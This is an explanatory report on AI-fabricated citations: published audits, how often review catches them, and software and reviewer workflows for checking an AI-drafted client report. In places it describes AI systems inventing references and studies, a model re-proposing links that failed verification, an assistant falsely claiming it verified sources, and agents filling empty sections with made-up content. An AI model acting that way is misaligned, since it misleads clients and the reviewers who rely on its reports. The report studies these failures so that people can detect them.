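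Topaz's team at Columbia University has also audited published papers, using software that looked for individual fabricated references instead of estimating an excess. Columbia Nursing's *Nearly 3,000 peer-reviewed medical papers have fake citations* (2026) reports that the software found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 of 2.5 million open-access medical papers from January 2023 to February 2026. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) reports that the share of papers with at least one fabricated reference rose from 1 in 2,828 in 2023 to 1 in 458 in 2025 and 1 in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026. That is a tenfold rise in affected papers; Columbia's figure of more than twelvefold counts the fabricated references.

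A later audit of 500,000 papers in science, engineering and computing found a smaller, nearly fourfold rise, from 1 in 1,600 papers in 2023 to 1 in 435 in the first quarter of 2026. Business News This Week (2026), which reprints Columbia's announcement, reports that two experts reviewed 400 of the flagged references and confirmed that 85.8% were fabricated. If the false alarms were spread evenly across papers, the true figure for early 2026 would be closer to 1 in 500. Over the whole period, physics had the highest rate, 25.6 affected papers per 10,000, and chemistry had the lowest, 4.3.

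The two teams' results differ much more than they appear to. Zhao and colleagues estimate that PubMed Central gained 8,140 fabricated references in August 2025 alone, twice as many as Columbia found in its medical papers over three years. The main reason is probably that Columbia checked only references with an identifier, and a fabricated reference often has none, or one that leads nowhere. Columbia also examined only the archive's open-access papers, which explains part of the gap. According to Practical Neurology, the audit tested how many of the flagged references were really fabricated but not how many fabrications the software missed. Columbia's figure of 1 in 277 is therefore best read as a minimum.

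Zhao and colleagues' estimate could be too high or too low. Unmatched references might have increased for other reasons, such as authors citing more very new work that the indexes don't yet hold. But the researchers also accepted a reference as real if Google Scholar showed several papers citing the same title, so they counted a fabrication as genuine if enough authors had copied it. They think their figure is too low. The link with AI is fairly strong either way, because the fields and papers with more signs of AI writing also had more unmatched references.

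Fabricated references also cause problems for reviewers when other documents copy them. Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of Google Scholar entries for works that don't exist, listed only because other papers cite them. The McKinsey report in EY's list had a similar history. Someone who finds a title in another document's references may conclude that the work exists, so a reviewer has to find the work itself to be sure.

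### What moderators and journals remove

arXiv also gave Zhao and colleagues access to 30,981 manuscripts that its moderators had rejected. By August 2025, 2.2% of the references in these manuscripts were fabricated, about 4.5 times the share in accepted ones. Even so, the researchers estimate that 78.8% of all fabricated references were in manuscripts that passed moderation.

arXiv moderators reject weak manuscripts, which contain more fabrications. They don't audit reference lists, so the 21.2% isn't really a catch rate for fabricated references. Some of the carelessness behind a fabricated reference probably shows in the text too, which would help a manager decide which drafts to check more closely. But a neat, competent paper with two invented references will usually get through.

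The team also followed 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references to their published versions. After editorial and peer review, 85.3% of the fabricated references in the preprints were still there. Review caught at most the other 14.7%, since authors may have cut some of those for unrelated reasons, such as deleting a paragraph. If one set of papers went through both moderation and journal review, and each removed the same share as it did here, about two-thirds of the fabricated references would survive (0.788 × 0.853 ≈ 67%).

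This catch rate is well below the third to a half of errors that professionals caught in the experiments on AI drafts, even though a fabricated reference is easier to confirm than a wrong fact. Peer reviewers concentrate on methods and results, and most of those in Xu and colleagues' survey admitted they don't check references thoroughly. They probably miss fabricated references more because they don't check them than because they can't detect them.

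Fake citations can pass review even when several reviewers read a paper. Fortune (2026) reports that GPTZero found them in at least 53 papers accepted by NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, where three or more reviewers had read each paper. Tay describes a separate study in which Sakai and colleagues found nearly 300 papers with at least one fabricated citation at three language technology conferences. Almost all of those papers were from 2025.

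More prestigious journals do only a little better. In PubMed Central, Zhao and colleagues found clearly fewer fabricated references in the tenth of journals with the highest impact and clearly more in the lowest tenth, but no steady pattern in between. Papers by larger teams also had fewer than those by small teams and single authors. A larger team has more people who might notice that a cited paper doesn't exist, which would be encouraging for firms that have several people read a draft. But affected papers also tended to come from people who had published much less before 2023, so experience may explain some of the difference.

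Published errors mostly go uncorrected. At the time of Columbia's medical audit, publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the affected papers. Journals had retracted two of the 619 affected papers in science and engineering. Howard Bauchner and Frederick Rivara, both former editors of medical journals, think that any paper with a hallucinated reference should be retracted. Topaz and David Resnik, who studies research integrity at the National Institutes of Health, would reserve retraction for papers whose conclusions depend on the reference. Most affected papers have only one or two hallucinated references, and Topaz, quoted by Retraction Watch, thinks many of these are honest mistakes by authors who didn't verify what an AI tool gave them.

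### Preprints compared with journal articles

In another Columbia result, 37.2 of every 10,000 papers on medRxiv, a server for medical preprints, contained a fabricated reference, compared with 16.4 of every 10,000 peer-reviewed articles. The peer-reviewed rate is about 56% lower (1 − 16.4/37.2), but this doesn't necessarily mean that reviewers catch more than half of the affected papers, which would be much better than the result above.

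But the two groups consist of different papers, and the gap could exist even if no reviewer checked a single reference. Suppose careful authors post 10,000 preprints, of which 16 contain a fabricated reference, and careless authors post another 10,000, of which 58 do. The overall rate is 37 per 10,000 preprints. If journals accept all the careful authors' papers and reject the others for poor methods, the rate among published articles will be 16 per 10,000, less than half the preprint rate.

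Fabricated references have become more common every year, which would widen the gap further if the preprints in the comparison are newer on average than the articles. Many journal articles also never appear on medRxiv, and these may come from fields where people use AI less.

Zhao and colleagues avoided most of these problems by following the same papers from preprint to journal. Their 14.7% is therefore a better estimate than the 56% of what happens to a fabricated reference during journal review. But it leaves out preprints that were never published in a journal. If editors rejected some of those because of their references, journals catch more than 14.7%.

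### The errors that nobody counted

All the evidence from scandals has the same limit. An error that a reviewer catches disappears from the document, and normally no record of it reaches the public. The number of known cases depends on three things:

known cases = D × (1 − c) × f

Here D is the number of drafts with serious errors, c is the share of those drafts that review corrects, and f is the share of the uncorrected ones that outsiders later expose. Suppose the big firms produced 500 such drafts, reviewers corrected 98% of them, and outsiders exposed half of the rest. There would be five known cases. There would also be five if the firms had produced only ten such drafts, reviewers had corrected none, and outsiders had exposed half. We therefore can't tell from the number of cases in the newspapers alone how well review works.

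Outsiders also see an unusual selection of documents. The EY, KPMG and PwC reports were published to promote the firms' expertise, not commissioned by clients. Firms may review such reports less strictly than client work, in which case the scandals make review look worse than it is. But most client reports are confidential, so outsiders cannot scan them, and an invented study in one could go unnoticed permanently. If the Marenian briefing goes to a single payments company, only that company is likely to find its errors. A count of all the reports GPTZero scanned, including those with no problems, would at least show how often public reports have problems.

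Caught errors occasionally become public. Topaz told CBS News, in *AI is fabricating citations in biomedical studies, researchers find*, that an AI app he used to polish one of his own papers inserted a fake citation, which passed several rounds of peer review before an editor noticed it. The case is public only because Topaz chose to describe it, and the experience led him to study the problem.

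Zhao and colleagues could estimate what arXiv's moderators stopped because the server had kept the rejected manuscripts. Consulting firms and law firms often have equivalent records, since their systems store both the assistant's draft and the version that went out. A firm could compare the two to count the errors its reviewers removed, then have someone check the final version against its sources. If reviewers had removed 12 errors and the check found eight more, the catch rate would be 12/20, or 60%. Since the check would probably miss some errors too, the true rate would be lower.

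## Which checks software and the assistant can do before a person reads

A program could have found most of the bad sources in EY's report before anyone read it, because a dead link returns an error and an invented title has no match in a catalogue. PwC's errors were harder to detect automatically, since finding them meant comparing a sentence with its source page. Reviewers have to do more of the checking themselves when it depends more on meaning.

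### Testing and repairing links

Rao and colleagues turned their link test into urlhealth, a free 83-line program that an assistant can run on its own citations. It labels links as live, stale or probably fabricated, much as the study did. If the check returns anything other than a working page or "404 not found", such as a refusal or a timeout, the program labels the link "unknown".

The researchers gave the tool to three models with web search and asked them 435 questions written by experts. The models could test their links, replace the bad ones and test again. Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged about four rounds per question and Gemini 2.5 Pro fewer than two.

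| Model | Dead links without the tool | Dead links in final answers | Unknown, of all links proposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 16.0% | 0.6% | 19.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.1% | 0.1% | 10.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.9% | 0.8% | 20.2% |

The final rates are very low, but it is less clear how much of the drop the tool caused. GPT-5.1's searches returned 46 links per question in the same team's comparison of fields, while here the model proposed 11. If the figures without the tool also describe search results, the models may have avoided some dead links by citing fewer pages.

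The unknown links are a bigger problem for a reviewer. Most of them work, but 11% of a sample were dead when the team reopened them in a real browser. If a fifth of a report's links are unknown and 11% of those are dead, the dead links that the test misses make up about 2% of all links, or roughly one link in a report of 40. Claude's true share of dead links would then be nearer 3% than 0.8%. Someone has to click on the unknown links, which takes a few minutes.

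The tool also works only if the model acts on its results. In an early trial, the small model GPT-5-nano ran the test and then kept proposing links that had just failed it. About 7.5% of the links in its final answers were dead, and 48 fabricated links survived as many as 14 rounds of correction. A firm can avoid relying on the model by using a program that repeats the test on the finished file and marks every failure for the reviewer.

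A repaired link can also hide an error. Rao and colleagues counted how many of the final links worked, not how many supported the text. If the assistant replaces the dead ministry link in the Marenian briefing with the ministry's homepage, the new link works, but the reviewer loses an obvious sign that something was wrong. The program should therefore keep a list of replaced links. For a stale link, the archived copy is usually a better replacement than a new page, because it may be what the assistant read.

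### Citing only pages that the assistant has opened

A stricter design prevents fabricated links instead of repairing them. The system keeps a numbered list of the pages the assistant opened during the task. To cite a page, the model gives its number, and an ordinary program inserts the address. The model never writes an address, so it can't invent one or copy one wrongly.

Rao and colleagues call this one of the two most pressing next steps, but they didn't test it. They describe an early example, OpenAI's WebGPT, which collected its references from pages it had visited.

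The rule does nothing about unsupported citations, since the central bank's notice would be on the list whether the briefing gave six months or twelve. It may also push assistants towards weaker sources. Many official and academic sites block automated visitors, so an assistant that can't open the Marenian regulation couldn't cite it and might cite a news article instead. The reviewer would see a working link to a page the assistant had read, and might not ask why the regulation was missing. A list of the pages the assistant tried and failed to open would be a useful addition.

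### Looking up references in databases

If a reference has no link, software can search catalogues for its title and compare the details. The system described in *CiteAudit* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) extracts the reference from the document and checks it against references it has already confirmed. If that fails, it searches the web, then scholarly databases, and a language model checks whether the title, authors and other details match the results. The system checks ten references in about 11 seconds.

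The system correctly classified 96.6% of references in a test where the researchers had created the bad references by altering real ones, and 94.9% of references from real manuscripts. Rao and colleagues quote 97% and 90%, apparently from an earlier version of the paper.

Despite those accuracy figures, a quarter of the system's flags in the real manuscripts were false alarms. It caught 444 of 467 bad references but also flagged 149 of 2,889 good ones. The share of false alarms would be higher in a typical client report, where bad references are rarer. If one of a report's 40 references is invented, the system will probably flag it, along with about two good ones (39 × 149/2,889). Looking up those three is still far less work than looking up all 40.

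A general-purpose chatbot is a poor substitute for such a system. GPT-5.2 raised no false alarms on the artificial test but flagged 48% of the good references from real manuscripts, where formatting is messier and details are often missing. GPTZero, whose software exposed three of the Big Four, flagged 47% of those good references and missed 28% of the bad ones. Shi and colleagues designed both the tests and the system that did best, so the others might do better in an independent comparison.

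Many checkers must answer "real" or "fake", even when a person should decide. *Source or It Didn't Happen* (Li, Lin and Ma, 2026) presents CiteTracer, which has a third answer for such cases, for example when an author is listed as Kate in one place and Katherine in another. The researchers tried it on 957 references that conference organisers had rejected as fabricated. It labelled 929 of them (97.1%) fabricated and sent the other 28 to a person, so none passed as real.

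That set contained only bad references, so it couldn't reveal false alarms. In a separate test, CiteTracer wrongly called 3.3% of correct references fabricated when it received them as structured data, and 6.8% when it read them from a PDF. Where possible, a firm should run the check on the writer's original reference list rather than the finished PDF. Li and colleagues warn that a person should verify each flag before anyone draws conclusions about the writer.

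Both systems suit academic papers better than client reports. CiteTracer sends every blog post and forum thread to a person, because academic indexes don't cover them. Consultants also cite a lot of press releases, regulators' notices and studies from small institutes, which are often missing from those indexes too. The software couldn't distinguish the invented study from the Marenian Institute of Financial Law from a real one that the institute never put online. The reviewer would have to ask the institute for a copy or cut the sentence that cites it.

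### Comparing a claim with its source

The simplest way to help with unsupported citations is to make the assistant quote the passage it relies on. A program can then search the cited page for those exact words, which takes no judgement. If the quotation isn't there, the assistant invented or altered it. When the program finds the words, the reviewer can compare two sentences instead of searching a long document. In the Marenian briefing, "within six months" would appear beside the claim that firms have twelve months.

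Rao and colleagues describe GopherCite, a system trained to answer with word-for-word quotations. About 80% of its answers to one set of common questions were plausible and supported by the quotation. Its developers warned that a claim with supporting evidence can still be false, since the source may be wrong. An accurate quotation can also be misleading. The assistant might quote a deadline from the neighbouring country's law, or quote the rule on local servers but leave out the next sentence, which exempts small firms.

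An LLM judge, like the one in Onweller and colleagues' test, can do some of the comparison. Rao and colleagues report that one such system, SemanticCite, classified support correctly 84% of the time. Another, CiteGuard, matched statements with sources almost as well as people did (68% against 70%), though the task seems to have been hard for everyone, given how low the human score was.

The results of automatic citation checks depend heavily on the method used. CiteEval, a newer way of rating citations, had a correlation of 0.73 with human ratings, while an older automatic method had only 0.22. A firm that buys a checking tool should first try it on some of its own reports, because approval from an unreliable tool may do more harm than no approval.

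The model that wrote the draft can sometimes check it too, since Zyskind's systems rejected most of their own wrong claims when prompted about each cited paper separately.

All these methods need to read the page. CiteGuard doesn't flag fabricated links, so the link test has to come first. The judge can't read pages behind paywalls or on sites that block automated visitors, so the reviewer should see those citations marked as unchecked, not mixed in with the ones that passed.

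### Searching a whole report for mistakes

Some errors aren't tied to a citation, such as a total that doesn't add up or a conclusion that contradicts an earlier chapter. To find these, a model can read the whole document and list whatever looks wrong. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers to test how many such reviews would catch. Litvak altered some clauses and deleted others, after simpler errors proved too easy for the models.

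GPT-5.5 with extra reasoning caught the most errors, 71, and Reviewer3, a commercial tool, caught the fewest, 30. All the systems together caught 93. Running the same model three times added nothing, so the gain came from combining different systems. Refine.ink, a paid service, caught 57 and cost about $50 a paper, compared with 30 cents for GPT-5.5, but it caught the most errors that no other system found.

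That is much higher than the human catch rates from similar experiments, but Litvak didn't measure false alarms. GPT-5.5 made 512 comments on the ten papers, about 51 per paper, and caught about seven planted errors in each. Many of the other comments may be correct, because the original papers already had flaws. Pooling all 11 configurations would give a reviewer about 364 comments per paper, including many duplicates, which is too many to sort in an afternoon. The figure of 93 therefore isn't a realistic goal for a firm.

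In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) built a checker in which GPT-5 lists objective mistakes and a second pass removes doubtful ones. The checker flagged 316 possible mistakes in 60 published AI papers, about five per paper, and experts confirmed 83.2% of them. It also found 60% of 90 planted errors, including 56% of those in ordinary text and 67% of those in formulas.

For a client report, five flags, four of them correct, are probably more useful than 51 comments of unknown quality, even though the checker misses more errors. The experts were the paper's own authors, who may have judged their system generously. The checker also had no search tool, so it could detect that EY's report gave two incompatible values for the world's loyalty points, but it couldn't have looked up whether the McKinsey report existed.

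### Why omissions are hard for a judge

Every system in Litvak's test missed the same seven errors, all of them omissions. For example, Litvak had removed one paper's statement that the researchers had reported all their measures, and no system flagged its absence. Fox and colleagues show that this weakness is general. They built 500 pairs of medical notes, one complete and the other with a single error, then tested eight designs of LLM judge that could read both the note and the consultation transcript.

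The measure was how often a judge rated the flawed note below its correct twin, and 0.5 would be no better than tossing a coin. The judges scored 0.79 to 0.94 when the error was something added or altered, and 0.50 to 0.63 when it was an omission. Rewording the instructions and taking votes among several judgements made the judges stricter or more lenient, but no better at telling the notes apart.

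Fox and colleagues suggest that the question "is anything missing?" gives a model no text to check. Two other methods worked better because they first listed the facts in the transcript, then checked whether each fact was in the note. A version with a separate check for each fact detected 24.6% of the notes with omissions and raised false alarms on 2.7% of complete notes. A cheaper version that did everything in one request detected 36.9%, with false alarms on 6.2%.

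A firm could use the same method on the Marenian briefing by having software list every rule in the regulation, including the exemption for small firms, and check the briefing for each. Most laws contain dozens of rules that don't belong in a short briefing, so someone who knows the client would have to decide which ones the briefing should cover. The method also can't help if the assistant never found the regulation. Even on medical notes, where the complete source was available, the method missed about two-thirds of the omissions. Finding omissions is therefore mainly a job for people, and the physicians who reviewed AI drafts caught them about as often as other errors.

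### What the assistant should admit

Some of these checks would be unnecessary if the assistant admitted what it couldn't find. The Marenian briefing would be better with the sentence "I found no estimate of the cost" than with an invented study. OpenAI asks its models for this kind of candour. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, released on 29 October 2026, announces a new version of the document that sets out how they should behave. Its five values include honesty and transparency. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) explains that this value covers the model's knowledge, actions and uncertainty. An assistant that reports having verified 24 references when it hasn't therefore violates this value, even if the references are good.

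The examples in the document concern everyday tasks, but some also apply to research. Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* describes a user who wants the model to get a $150 airline fee cancelled by any means. The airline makes exceptions only for bereaved passengers. The model must not invent a death in the family, and it has to admit that it failed before asking whether the user will pay. A research assistant that can't find a cost estimate is in a similar situation, because it could complete the task by making one up.

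Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports another example, in which the model compares job offers using priorities the user mentioned earlier. The model may do this if it states its assumptions and lets the user correct them. An assistant that assumed the payments company had more than 5,000 Marenian customers would likewise have to say so, and the client could then point out the mistake.

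Anthropic's counterpart to OpenAI's Model Spec is a written constitution for its Claude models. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, by the blogger thezvi, contrasts OpenAI's rules of action with the constitution's emphasis on character and virtue. A reviewer can't rely on either document to describe what the assistant did. OpenAI concedes that its current models don't yet fully follow the new guidance, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*. Zyskind's results fit this, since GPT-6 Astra rarely said plainly that a question was unstudied, though it could identify such questions when asked directly.

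Firms can also tell the assistant to leave a section empty when the search finds nothing, to mark each sentence it wrote from memory, and to end the report with a list of failed searches. The instruction to leave sections empty matters most when the client has asked for a fixed structure, because agents tend to fill empty sections with made-up content.

Wherever possible, the marks should come from the system's records rather than the model's account of its own work. A log of searches and page visits can show that the assistant never opened the central bank's notice, or that none of its queries were about exemptions. Under the new Model Spec, as thezvi notes, models should also make their actions clear to the people overseeing them, but a log records those actions whether or not the model does so.

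Marking a particular sentence probably helps a reviewer more than a general warning that AI can make mistakes. The evidence is indirect because the experiments tested the two separately. In the study by Nahar and colleagues, a general warning barely changed how people rated subtle errors. In the study by Bedi and colleagues, clinicians found about ten percentage points more of the omissions when software had marked possible ones, but only three clinicians took part, so the difference could be partly chance.

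A reviewer who sees five marked sentences may also assume that the rest are safe, as Lijo's AI reviewers did when told that errors were rare. "Not checked" should therefore look different on the page from "checked and supported".

### Dividing the work on a report with 40 citations

Suppose the Marenian briefing has grown into a report with 40 citations. All the links work after the assistant's repairs, but eight of the citations don't support their claims. The numbers of errors below follow from the rates given above, but the minutes are assumptions because none of these studies timed a person doing this work.

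The software can't open eight of the 40 pages, in line with the 20% of links that urlhealth couldn't classify. An LLM judge reads the other 32. If it judges both supported and unsupported citations correctly 84% of the time, it flags nine or ten citations, five of which are unsupported. It passes the remaining 22 or so, including one that is unsupported.

The reviewer then reads about 18 sources, the eight the software couldn't open and the ten it flagged. On average, these account for seven of the eight unsupported citations. A reviewer who picked 18 sources at random would expect to find only three or four. For the other 22 sources, the reviewer compares each claim with the passage the assistant quoted.

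| Task | What software does first | What the reviewer does | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unclear and flagged citations | Tests links and judges support | Reads the relevant part of 18 sources | 108 minutes |
| Citations that passed | Confirms that each quotation is on the page | Compares 22 claims with their quotations | 22 minutes |
| Studies cited by title | Looks them up in databases | Searches for three without a clear match | 15 minutes |
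| Figures and dates without a citation | Lists them | Finds a source for each of ten, or cuts it | 20 minutes |
| Contradictions within the report | Flags five possible mistakes | Decides which are real | 10 minutes |
| Omissions | Lists the rules in the main documents | Reads the regulation and the central bank's notice in full | 60 minutes |

The total is just under four hours. The reviewer has six minutes per source, enough for about 40 sentences at the pace of Bedi's clinicians, so they read only the passage around each claim. Without software to sort the citations, the reviewer would need almost two more hours to give all 40 sources six minutes each.

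Saving the reviewer time doesn't necessarily reduce the number of errors they miss. If they notice only half of the bad citations they look at, four of the eight remain, the same number as if they had read all 40 sources with the same care. The flags improve the report only if they change how the reviewer reads. One way is to keep a flagged claim only if the reviewer can copy out the passage that supports it, rather than keeping it unless they find a problem. A tired reviewer who finds no supporting passage then cuts the claim, even if it happens to be true.

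For this client, the final hour of review should be the last part a firm cuts, though software can't shorten it much and a firm in a hurry will be tempted to skip it. In that hour, the reviewer reads the regulation, which contains the exemption, and the notice, which contains the deadline, and so has a chance to catch the two errors that would harm the client most. If there is only one hour for the whole review, the reviewer should spend it on these two documents and cut the flagged claims that nobody has time to check.
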